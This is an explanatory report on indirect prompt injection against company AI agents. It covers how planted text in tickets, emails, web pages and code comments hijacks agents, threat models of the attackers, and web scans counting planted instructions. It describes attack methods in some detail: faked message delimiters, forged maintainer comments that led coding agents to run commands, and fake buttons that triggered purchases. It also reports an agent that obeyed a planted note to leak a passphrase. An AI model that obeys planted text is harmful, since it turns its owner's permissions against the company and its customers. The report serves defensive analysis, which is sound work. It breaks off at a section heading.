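# Who plants instructions in the content that company AI agents read: threat models, evidence and controls

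## What company AI agents read, and how planted instructions work

An enterprise agent is an AI system that reads a company's content and takes actions, such as sending messages, paying invoices, editing files or querying databases, with permissions the company gave it. Its core is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produces text by predicting what should come next. A chatbot's text goes to a person, while an agent's text also goes to other software, which acts on it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), guidance that six government agencies from five countries issued jointly in May (CISA, 2026), makes a similar distinction. It describes generative AI as making content for people to use, and agentic AI as connecting to software systems and being able to plan and act without a human stepping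 in. These connections to other software are usually called tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

Much of what these agents read comes from outside the company. Customers write support tickets, suppliers write invoices, and anyone can send an email. Indirect prompt injection ("injection" below) means placing instructions in content that an AI system will read while working for someone else. In this report, an attacker is anyone who plants an instruction meant to turn an agent against the interests of those it serves, whether or not that person is a criminal. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced and named the technique in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), and demonstrated it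 against Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems.

### One ticket, in five steps

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. The agent's software keeps a running text, called the context, that starts with the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's request. The software sends the whole context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a mailbox search. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the context and sends the context back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. So when an agent "reads" a document, the document's text is added to the same context that holds the developer's instructions.

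Suppose a company sells booking software to hotels. Its support agent answers routine tickets, so the company lets it look up any customer's record.

1. A customer files a ticket through the company's web form. Most of the ticket describes a login problem. One paragraph, worded like a note from the company's own support team, asks for other hotels' contact details and contract prices to go into the answer.
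2. The ticketing system stores the ticket. Nothing else happens, perhaps for days.
3. The agent reaches the ticket in the course of its ordinary work. A tool fetches the text, and the software adds it to the context.
4. The model takes the odd paragraph for an order. Its next output is a database query for the other hotels' records. The database checks the agent's credentials, finds them valid and returns the data.
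5. The agent writes a reply with the data in it, and the ticketing system emails the reply to the customer.

The customer had write access, which is the ability to put text where an agent will read it. The ticket was the entry point, where the planted text came in. The reply was the outbound channel, which is any route an agent can use to send data or money out of the company.

Nobody stole a password here, and everything except the model worked as its designers intended. An administrator checking the database log afterwards would find a permitted query from a permitted account. The customer was absent when the damage happened, and no employee had to click on anything. The delay can also be much longer than a few days. Some agents keep a memory between sessions, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks in which planted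 text enters that memory in one session and takes effect in another, so no single session's record contains both events.

### Why the model takes text for an order

A person who opens the ticket sees the customer's words in a box on a form. The software gives the model the entire context as one sequence of tokens, which are words and pieces of words, with no box to set the customer's words apart. The model predicts the next token from all of them. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that these models are useful because they follow instructions found in text. However, they also follow instructions from the wrong people.

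Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately so that it never runs the input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this fix isn't available for language models, because they don't separate instructions from data and only predict the next token. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as developers can stop SQL injection.

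That argument is incomplete, because a model that reads one stream could in principle learn to respect labels within it. Developers try to teach this by wrapping each piece of the context in markers that identify it as the developer's, the user's or a tool's, and by training the model to rank the sources. Chu gives the usual order, from highest to lowest, as the developer, the operator (the company that deploys the agent), the user and the environment (everything the agent's tools bring back). A support ticket belongs to the environment, so the model should not obey any instructions in it.

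Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal activity reflects the labels on the text it reads. They put passages of ordinary web text under each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four models, the classifier gave these messages a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text and at most a 20 percent probability of being tool output, so the way the text sounded outweighed its label. Simply stating in the text that it came from the user also raised the probability the classifier gave to user text. The higher that probability was for a planted command, the more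 often agents obeyed it.

The four models were mid-sized, so the figures may not apply to the largest commercial ones. Training also helps. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks the company knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. Ye and colleagues would reply that such models have memorised what known attacks look like but still do not track where text comes from, so attacks with new wording could succeed. On either account, the model has learned a tendency to separate instructions from data, but no software enforces that separation. A support agent may read thousands of tickets a week, and it could follow an instruction planted in any of them.

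The main contribution of Choi and colleagues is to show that better separation of instructions from data would still leave a gap. They planted text that contains no instructions and is made to look like facts the agent has reason to trust. In one example, the body of an email contains characters that resemble the formatting between messages, so the model mistakes the rest of the body for a second email from a known colleague. The agent still does the job its user asked for, but uses the attacker's facts. Choi and colleagues count this as a form of indirect prompt injection, and it matters wherever an agent decides what to do based on who sent something.

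### How injection differs from jailbreaking and phishing

In jailbreaking, the user tries to get round the system's rules, typically to make a chatbot produce something its developer forbids, whereas in injection the user is usually the victim. Google makes the same distinction in its survey of planted instructions on the public web. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as somebody else's problem, since a jailbroken chatbot that gives out a recipe for napalm mostly embarrasses the company that built it.

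The distinction between direct and indirect attacks is less clear for agents that deal with the public. If the hotel customer had typed the same paragraph into a live chat window, many engineers would call the customer a user and the attack direct, but the company would have lost the same records. The important fact for the company is that the agent works on its behalf and the customer does not.

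Phishing is a closer analogy. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the two because in both, a third party sends a deceptive message and hopes the recipient will act on it. OpenAI also finds that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, more than blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions. But phishing needs a person to read the message and fall for it, while injection can use text that no person sees, such as white letters on a white page. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that injection against office assistants may need no action from the user. A phisher who obtains a password must also still log in and use it, whereas an agent is already logged in.

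### What an attacker needs

A planted instruction can do harm only if the attacker can write to content the agent reads, the agent has more authority than the attacker, and the agent can send data out or take some other harmful action. The attack in the hotel example fails if any of these conditions is missing. If the agent could have opened only the record of the customer who filed the ticket, the planted paragraph would have given that customer no new access. If every reply had needed an employee's approval, the other hotels' data would probably have stayed inside the company.

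Willison's "lethal trifecta" describes the conditions for data theft, which are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) keeps the untrusted content but broadens the other two conditions to include access to sensitive systems and the ability to change something. Meta advises against giving an agent all three properties in one session without human supervision. OpenAI lists only two conditions, a "source", meaning a way to influence the agent, and a "sink", meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Meta's version suits companies better than Willison's, because an agent that cannot communicate externally can still delete files or approve a bad supplier.

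Some of the ways an agent can send data out are also easy to miss. Email is obvious, but an agent that can load an image from a web address can leak data too, because the address can contain stolen data that the server's owner can then read. Willison adds that a link can leak data in the same way if the user clicks it.

### The confused deputy

The condition about authority is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Hardy, tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. Administrators let the compiler write to its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, but the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one day a user named the billing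 file. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote it and the billing information was lost.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy argued that the compiler failed because it "serves two masters", with some authority from each and no way to keep the two apart. The support agent is in the same position when it queries the hotel database. Surapani and colleagues use this comparison to explain injection, in which untrusted content gets the agent to act with the authority of the human it works for. They argue that a valid credential is little evidence that an action is authorised, so each time the agent uses a tool, the system should check whether the right person authorised that action for that task.

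*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for an agent that obeys a genuine, logged-in user who lacks the necessary permission. For example, an employee asks for everyone's salary, and the agent fetches it from a personnel database that the employee cannot open. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Limiting the agent to the permissions of whoever is asking would stop that employee, but it would not stop an injection in a document that the head of personnel asks the agent to summarise, because the head of personnel is allowed to see the salaries.

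Hardy's remedy for Tymshare was for the system to give the compiler a separate key for each file, and for the compiler to present the user's key when it wrote the user's output. This works because a compiler's code can keep its two jobs apart. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable" deputy because it has no such separation inside it. He advises designers to treat the agent's tools as if an attacker controlled them directly, and to ask how bad that would be.

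### Five common agents

The answer depends on the job the company has given the agent.

| Agent | Who can write to what it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mail assistant | Anyone who has the email address; colleagues who share files | Search the mailbox, summarise messages, send replies and new mail |
| Support agent | Customers, and anyone who can fill in the contact form | Look up customer records, answer tickets, grant refunds |
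| Accounts-payable agent | Suppliers, and anyone who can email the invoice inbox | Match invoices to orders, change bank details, schedule payments |
| Coding agent | Colleagues; on public projects, anyone who can post a comment or propose a change | Edit code, run commands, merge changes, use stored credentials |
| CV screener | Applicants and recruitment agencies | Score candidates, reject them or pass them on for interview |

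Mail assistants are the most exposed to planted instructions. In Meta's example, a spam message gets an assistant to collect the private contents of a mailbox and forward them. Surapani and colleagues observe that an inbox is both a system the agent is allowed to read and a source of hostile text, so a company cannot simply sort its systems into safe and unsafe ones.

Who can write the text that a coding agent reads depends heavily on where the code is hosted. Choi and colleagues posted a comment on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, written to look like it came from a project's maintainer, and coding agents that read it ran the commands it contained. Meta describes an internal coding agent that filters everything it reads by author, which excludes text from outsiders but not from the company's own staff.

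Money can leave a company by the same routes as data when an agent handles refunds or payments. OpenAI compares the support agent to a human employee who can give out refunds and gift cards, and whose employer caps the amounts because it expects customers to mislead the employee occasionally. Payments are usually larger than refunds and harder to reverse. A company can restrict its accounts-payable agent to email from known suppliers, but messages from a criminal who has taken over a supplier's account will pass that check.

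An attack on a CV screener can work without an outbound channel. In David C's example, a candidate hides a line of text in a CV that tells the system to approve it for interview. No data leaves the company, and the harm is that someone else has made its decision. The candidate has to use their real name, unlike the person behind a fake invoice, and this affects how much each of them risks.

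## How threat models describe the attacker

A threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they can reach, what they know, what they want and what they risk. For example, a job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV differs from a criminal who emails a fake invoice in what they can reach, know and lose. Papers on injection usually specify the attacker's reach, knowledge and aims with some care, but they tend to leave out the attacker's relationship to the company and what happens to the attacker if the attempt fails.

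### Position, knowledge, goal and persistence

Chu finds that most earlier surveys describe attackers only by their goals, and adds position, knowledge and persistence. Position is the attacker's access to the system. An external attacker can only put content where the agent might find it, a semi-trusted one has legitimate but limited access, and a supply-chain attacker can tamper with the model or its tools before the company installs them. Knowledge ranges from black-box, where the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, through gray-box, where the attacker also knows how the system is built, to white-box, where the attacker also knows the model's weights (the numbers set during training). The goal may be to steal data, change what the agent does or stop it working. Persistence distinguishes a single attempt from a campaign over many sessions.

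The hotel customer who planted a paragraph in a support ticket was a black-box attacker who tried once to steal data. The customer's position is harder to classify. The customer had an account with the company, which suggests "semi-trusted", but could reach the agent only by writing a ticket, which suggests "external".

Chu also lists six kinds of actor whom a designer might wrongly trust: the developer, the operator, the user, other agents, suppliers of software components, and the environment. Everyone who plants text in a document belongs to the environment, so a spammer, a supplier and a resentful employee fall into the same category. This works for an engineer, since the agent shouldn't follow instructions in any of their documents, but a company that wants to know who is likely to plant them needs narrower categories.

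### How much researchers let the attacker know

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, start from Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows everything about a system except its secret key. Their attacker knows the agent's prompt templates and tool definitions, but can only write to content that the agent will read. They separately vary the attacker's access to the model and knowledge of the task. Access is either white-box or limited to sending the model text and reading its replies. A "single-task" attacker knows exactly what the user will ask and what the agent will find, including file names and addresses. A "task-universal" attacker has to write one text that works across many possible requests to, say, an email assistant, without knowing those details.

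In their tests, the universal texts did at least as well as the tailored ones. Hofer and colleagues point out that the agent's context already holds the tool names and other details an attack needs, so the planted text can use them without containing them. An attacker's ignorance of the task therefore protects a company less than one might expect. The attacker's lack of access to the model gave more protection, because texts tuned on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5.

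Other papers give the attacker different advantages. *RedVisor* (2026) gives the attacker every parameter of both the model and the defence. *AutoPI* (2026) tells the attacker the user's current task. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), participants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact action they had to trigger. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticises earlier work for letting attackers change anything in the agent's surroundings.

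Fewer threat models assume access to the model itself than these examples suggest. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 37 attack papers and found that 9 assumed white-box access and 28 black-box. "Black-box" here means only that the attacker cannot see inside the model, and such an attacker may still know the prompts, the tools and the task. *ARGUS* (2025), a defence for agents that handle images and audio, assumes a weak attacker who knows only what an ordinary user of the application could find out.

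Few real people know everything about a company's agent. If it runs on an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, anyone can get them; otherwise only the developer's staff have them. The company's engineers, its contractors and the agent's vendor know the prompts and tools. Outsiders can learn a good deal about an agent that is on general sale. Choi and colleagues list ways to work out an agent's data format, including reading published source code and running the agent locally while intercepting its traffic. If the format exists only on a remote server, an attacker would have to get the model to reveal it, which may fail.

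Usually only the user and a few colleagues know the exact task, but an outsider can often guess it. An accounts-payable agent, for example, does only a few things with an invoice. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who relies on this kind of guess. The attacker is a vendor, buyer or code contributor who knows the system's public structure and which decisions their own documents will probably be relevant to, but hasn't seen the user's request or anyone else's private records. Of all these threat models, this one comes closest to describing a real supplier.

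*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) associates white-box attacks with insiders, open-source systems and leaked models. The link to insiders fits an engineer who maintains the agent, but a payroll clerk is also an insider and may know less about the agent than a supplier with a good software team.

It makes sense to test a defence against a strong attacker, since a defence that survives one should survive weaker ones. But the results are misleading if readers take them as a forecast. *AutoPI* warns against this, noting that a real attacker rarely knows the target's set-up and risks being caught with every failed attempt. Dziemian and colleagues call their own results an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. Similar criticism of threat models predates agents. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson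 and colleagues, 2022) argued that real attackers of machine-learning systems favour much simpler tactics than researchers do. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues) compared the six most studied attacks with how companies actually use AI, because researchers often study models in isolation while companies run them as parts of larger systems.

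### Five attackers a company can recognise

Companies already keep track of whom they deal with, so this report groups attackers into five classes by their relationship to the company. A stranger has no dealings with the company. A customer buys from it or uses its service. A vendor sells or wants to sell to it, and acts in its own name. A compromised partner is a genuine supplier, customer or adviser whose account or system is controlled by a criminal, who writes messages under the partner's real name. An insider is an employee or contractor with legitimate access to the company's systems. The entries below are judgements about typical cases, not measurements.

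| Attacker | Write access | Knowledge of the agent | Motive | Traceability | Easier alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Web pages, open inboxes, contact forms, public code projects | Whatever is public, which is a lot if the agent is on general sale | Money, data, promotion, curiosity | Low; accounts are disposable | Phishing and other fraud against people |
| Customer | Tickets, reviews, uploaded files | Learns from repeated dealings with it | Refunds, better terms, other customers' data | High; has an account and often payment details | Complaining, disputing a charge, misleading staff |
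| Vendor | Quotes, invoices, manuals, product pages | Knows which decisions its documents feed | Sales, higher prices | High, but the text may pass for marketing | Advertising, discounts, sales calls |
| Compromised partner | Existing email threads and shared folders, under a trusted name | Can read past correspondence about people, amounts and procedures | Diverted payments, data | Low for the criminal; the trail leads to the partner | Asking staff to change bank details |
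| Insider | Internal files, tickets, code, sometimes the agent's own instructions | From a casual user's to complete | Money, grievance, advantage at work | High, unless a colleague's agent takes the action | Copying the data, or asking the agent for it |

One person can move between rows. A criminal who starts as a stranger and phishes a supplier's password becomes a compromised partner, with better write access, more knowledge and a stolen account to lose.

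### The cost-benefit argument

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that ordinary internet users can be safe without blocking every possible attack, because criminals who want money must make a profit on average. This would explain why nearly everyone ignores most security advice without suffering constant harm. In symbols, the criminal needs E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain over all attempts, including failures, and C includes the cost of finding victims and of turning access into money. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a password based on a dog's name. Knowing the name might occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

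Applied to injection, the reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People plant instructions only when this serves them better than their other means.
2. Insiders and account thieves often have better means. An employee can copy a file. A thief in a supplier's mailbox can commit business email compromise (BEC), fraud in which a criminal impersonates or takes over a business email account to redirect money or obtain data.
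3. So strangers and self-interested vendors should make most of the attempts.

The first premise is too strong when planting text costs almost nothing, because people don't have to choose between planting text and other methods. A criminal who is already sending a fake invoice can add a hidden paragraph for free. The paragraph only has to be worth adding, which means pG > C + qL, where p is the chance that the agent obeys, G the gain, C the cost of the text, q the chance that the text gives the attacker away, and L what the attacker then loses. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of false news planted for AI trading agents, shows that C can be tiny. It puts the cost of generating an item at under one cent, with no extra cost for each additional agent that reads it.

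When C is close to zero, a low p does little to deter attackers. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) finds this in a game-theory model of attacks on AI search. Pushing the success rate towards zero does not by itself guarantee good behaviour, but penalties that apply even to failed attempts can change the attacker's calculation. Deterrence then depends mainly on qL, which differs greatly between the classes of attacker. A stranger with a disposable account loses almost nothing if caught. A thief inside a supplier's mailbox could lose access to it if a clerk notices an odd paragraph, so the first premise roughly holds for that thief.

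Herley would object that costs are never zero, because if they were, spam would overwhelm all other traffic. One remaining cost is finding targets, since an outsider can't see which companies let an agent pay invoices. Suppose one company in 10,000 does, and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among suitable companies than among the rest. The attacker could instead send the same text to everyone. Herley calls such attacks scalable because doubling the number of targets adds little to the cost, but notes that they are very visible and alert defenders.

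Automation weakens this constraint. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. Attackers used to choose between reaching many victims and tailoring attacks to each one, because tailoring took hours of human work. Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, for passwords. The models found over 600, about twice as many as a conventional tool, but cost roughly $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the tool. A stranger could similarly have a model read a company's website and job advertisements and write text suited to its agents. But the same model can also write phishing emails to the company's staff, so automation makes strangers more dangerous but doesn't necessarily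 make them prefer injection to phishing.

Automation inside the company is a stronger objection to the argument. The second premise assumes that a thief with a stolen account can simply ask a clerk to change the bank details. Once an agent handles these requests instead of the clerk, the same email goes to the agent, and the thief has carried out something very like an injection without choosing it over fraud.

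For insiders, the second premise depends on whose permissions the agent uses. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a company-wide coding assistant that runs on the company's credentials, so employees can just ask it for code they couldn't open themselves and don't need to plant anything. Planting instructions becomes useful when the agent takes requests only from someone else. In an example from *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025), Bob hides instructions in an email to Alice, and her assistant drafts a reply to him that includes the contents of documents only she can open. Hiding the instructions in a document they both edit would also work.

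The access log also helps hide him, because it shows Alice's assistant using Alice's permissions. But his email is still in her mailbox, so he would need to explain where the text came from. Vendors can explain their text much more easily, because text addressed to AI readers on a product page can pass for marketing or documentation. A vendor who gets caught can say that it was meant to help.

Vendors also avoid what Herley considers the hardest part of cybercrime, turning access into money. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so thieves need "money mules", people who pass the money on in a form the bank can't recall, and the supply of mules limits how much they can steal. A vendor whose product an agent has wrongly ranked first can invoice the customer as it would for any other sale.

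The conclusion holds up fairly well as a prediction of the number of attempts, and somewhat better for vendors than the argument alone suggests. It is weaker for account thieves, whose ordinary fraud becomes injection as agents replace clerks. Customers fall in between, because planting a line in a refund request takes no effort but the request carries their name. Herley limits the argument to financially motivated crime, so it doesn't cover a resentful employee or a curious researcher, who may plant text with no prospect of profit. The argument also doesn't predict losses, since one payment diverted through a real supplier's account could cost more than thousands of failed attempts by strangers.

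### False data that contains no instruction

Counting attackers also requires deciding what counts as an attack. In agent data injection, a technique described by Choi and colleagues, planted text passes for trusted facts. When a mail tool returns a message, some fields, such as the sender's address, come from the mail system, while the sender wrote the subject and body. Choi and colleagues call the first kind trusted data and the second untrusted. Only punctuation shows the model where each field starts and ends, and in their example the attacker imitates that punctuation to fake a second email. The mail tool marks the imitation punctuation as ordinary characters, so a conventional program would find one email. The model infers the structure from how the text looks rather than applying fixed rules, so it may find two.

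An attacker who plants instructions for an AI agent can succeed with punctuation that is only roughly right, whereas SQL injection requires exactly the right character because a database reads by strict rules. When Choi and colleagues replaced the real punctuation of a common data format with other symbols, even dollar signs, the attack on one model worked about as often.

They also formally define the difference from ordinary injection. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U. The model behaves as if A were part of I in instruction injection, and as if A were part of T in data injection. A defence that stops the model from treating A as instructions therefore does nothing to stop it from treating A as trusted data.

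The same trick works on other labels that agents rely on. Some web agents number the buttons on a page, and a product review can contain a line that looks like a "Read More" button but carries the number of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent trying to open more reviews then makes a purchase. Choi and colleagues also wrote a code change description that imitated the output of a review step. The coding agents treated the review as complete and merged the change without looking at the code.

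A plain lie is harder to classify. A forged invoice can work without fake delimiters, and the model reads it correctly. *ARGUS* (2026), a defence that checks whether evidence supports an agent's actions, cannot by itself stop the payment, because the only evidence available supports it. Zhang and colleagues count planted content as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine, whether or not it contains a command. In their example, the user has told the agent to go by the platform's order record, which allows a refund of $899.99, so a buyer's claim to $1,074.99 is an injection. If the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave, a false reason would be misinformation rather than an injection, because the buyer is the proper source for it.

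A thief who has broken into a supplier's email account might send the company new bank details. The message is an ordinary lie from a source with authority if the company lets suppliers change their details by email, but an injection if company policy takes bank details only from a verified record. A fraud investigator would call it business email compromise (BEC) in both cases.

### An employee who forwards a poisoned file

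A stranger emails a market report containing hidden instructions to someone in sales, who saves it to a shared folder. When an agent opens the file weeks later, the system lists the salesperson as the file's source.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) treats a source's label as something company policy sets, which may be wrong about who wrote the text. Many systems treat external email as untrusted and internal files as trusted, so a defence that restricts only untrusted sources would let through an internal report containing planted instructions. Chang and colleagues add that an agent shouldn't obey every instruction in a source just because it trusts the source, but agents don't reliably follow this principle. In a test from *APEX-Harm* (2026), an agent running on the model GLM 5.3 Flash found a note in a shared workspace telling it to record the project's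 passphrase in a shared file. It did so, and also completed its assigned task. An agent can also move planted text into a trusted source itself. Chang and colleagues discuss an attack on Microsoft's M365 Copilot in which a planted rule enters the assistant's memory and can later return as trusted guidance.

The attacker here is the stranger, because the employee did not plant the instructions. The stranger in effect has an insider's write access but not an insider's knowledge. An investigator who checks only the upload record will blame the employee, and a guilty employee can claim to have forwarded the content in good faith. Counts of insider attacks that rely on such records can therefore be too high or too low.

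### Vendor guidance that serves the customer

Some text addressed to AI readers is useful. A software vendor might use its manual to tell coding agents to avoid an outdated version of a function because it has a security flaw. The vendor has no authority over the customer's agent, but the customer would want the agent to comply.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* counts an instruction as injection only if it comes from an unauthorised source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's goal. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe, the line about oven temperature comes from an unauthorised source, but obeying it serves the user's goal, so it isn't injection. The manual is harmless by the same test. *ActGuard* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which exempts the normal steps of the user's task but flags any extra work that the task doesn't need. If the manual also told agents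 to scan the customer's other projects for the same flaw, *ActGuard* would probably flag it, even if most customers would be grateful. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) similarly allows outside content to guide the agent through the task but not to authorise a departure from it.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, doubt that any fixed rule can work. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on the email if the approval is real, but it often has no evidence to tell whether an attacker invented it. Rejecting all such claims would block genuine approvals, and accepting them would let in anyone who can write a plausible one. The argument is informal and is strongest where the agent can't check a claim, for instance by looking up the approval in the company's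 own records.

For the vendor's manual, the equivalent check is whether the advice is true and whose interests it serves. Advice to avoid a function with a known flaw passes if independent security notices confirm the flaw. Advice to rank the vendor's product above its rivals fails because that choice belongs to the customer. Whether the vendor shows the passage to human readers is a useful but inconclusive clue, since web pages routinely carry text for machines that browsers don't display. A search for phrases addressed to AI agents would find both honest guidance and self-serving text, but only a vendor who plants self-serving text is an attacker.

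## Field measurements of who plants instructions, and why

If the cost-benefit argument is right, strangers and vendors make most of the attempts to plant instructions. Researchers can partly check this by searching real content. So far they have searched public web pages and email, where one organisation can read a lot of other people's text. They counted planted text, and in nearly every case they couldn't tell whether an agent had read it.

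### Two scans of the public web

In April 2026, Google published a scan of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. A search for well-known injection phrases mostly turns up articles and research papers about injection, so Google narrowed its results in three stages. A text search found pages containing such phrases, Google's Gemini model classified each phrase as part of the page's subject or out of place, and then people reviewed the results.

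Most of the planted text was a prank, an advertisement or an attempt to keep AI systems away. Pranksters told AI systems to change their tone. Businesses asked them to promote the business over its rivals, in one case with a long passage that seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. One site owner tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. A few owners wanted summaries of their pages to include helpful context, which Google considered benign. Malicious text, meant to steal data or delete files, was rare and crude. Google mostly attributed it to individual website owners who were experimenting or joking, and saw little use of the data-theft methods researchers published in 2025.

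Google examined archived web pages and no agents, so its scan contains no evidence that criminals are hijacking companies' agents, although some press accounts have presented it that way. Reporters have described other finds in similar terms. Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants*, for example, blames "hackers" for text that the security company Forcepoint found on a live website. The text tells AI systems to refuse to summarise the page and to write a poem about corn. A site owner annoyed by crawlers is more likely to have written it than an intruder.

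Google also repeated its scan on several snapshots and found 32 percent more malicious text in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no absolute numbers, and the increase could easily be chance if it was only from 25 pages to 33. Chance would be a much less likely explanation for an increase from 2,500 to 3,300, though even that could come from a few websites with many pages.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases typical of injection. They found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers grouped similar matches and decided whether the text was addressed to an AI system or only discussed prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000.

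The study's headline total is larger, at 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. It includes pages from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The researchers searched these engines only for suspicious phrases, so the extra pages help show what people plant but not how often they plant it.

There are far fewer authors than pages. The 9,676 pages belong to 285 websites, and 54 templates account for 95 percent of the injections in the study. One website has 540 pages with instructions for AI systems to treat the page as the authoritative source on its topic. Half of the 2,042 websites in the full collection carry the same request to repeat a fixed phrase endlessly. Almost exactly as many use the same unusual HTTP header, a line of data that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. A single operator or piece of software may therefore be responsible for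 about half of the websites.

Khodayari and colleagues found at most 170 attempts to extract secrets or run commands, on at most 34 websites. If Google's malicious category is similarly concentrated, a handful of website owners could have produced the whole 32 percent increase.

The reviewers also sorted the injections by apparent purpose. The numbers below add up to more than 15,387 because one text can have several purposes.

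| Apparent purpose | Injections | Websites | Typical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | 1,864 | Asks for random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Forbids AI systems to reuse profiles or copyrighted work |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 | Asks any AI to put a telltale word in its reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Replaces the AI's task with an unrelated one |
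| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Demands praise, citations or recommendations |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | Asks for the AI's standing instructions or for secrets |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but they also conclude that it mainly targets crawlers and scrapers, the programs that copy websites' content in bulk, and that planted text appears mainly in the dispute between these programs' operators and website owners. Many of the people who planted the text in the top row are probably defending their own pages. This report still counts them as attackers if their text would spoil the work of an agent that a company has sent to research a supplier. A notice that forbids AI training is different, because the owner is usually entitled to make that request.

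Website operators wrote 81 percent of the Common Crawl injections. Another 18 percent were in material that other parties supply to a platform, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. Only 220 injections, on 127 pages (about one page in nine million), were in comments and posts by ordinary users. These are the closest match to a support ticket, because the people who wrote them were writing into a system that somebody else runs. But the rate is a poor guide to how often tickets contain injections. Most web pages have no comments, and a commenter has little to gain from whichever AI reads the page, whereas a customer who files a ticket may know that an agent will decide on a refund.

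Planted text also tends to stay in place. Khodayari and colleagues checked earlier copies of the same pages in the Internet Archive. Planted text was already present on 66 percent of the pages that had a copy from a year earlier, and on 93 percent of those with a copy from three months earlier. Criminals who expect to be noticed usually move more often, so the figures fit a website owner's standing policy better than a fraud campaign.

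The study's reviewers inferred from the wording that customer-support agents were the main targets of the 13 attempts at data theft and of 157 attempts to get an AI to run commands, such as deleting a database. But a company's support agent normally reads tickets and has little reason to visit a stranger's home page, so many of these texts may never reach one. Khodayari and colleagues argue that even rare attempts could be serious, because support agents often have access to customer records and payment systems.

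Both scans looked for known phrases in public text, so they miss new wording, most languages other than English, and everything behind a login. A website can also show planted text only to AI agents and serve a clean page to Common Crawl. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their figures a lower bound. The scans are also likely to miss the more skilled attackers, who avoid known phrases and hide from crawlers, and this is part of the reason the text they found is crude.

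### Grading planted text by intent

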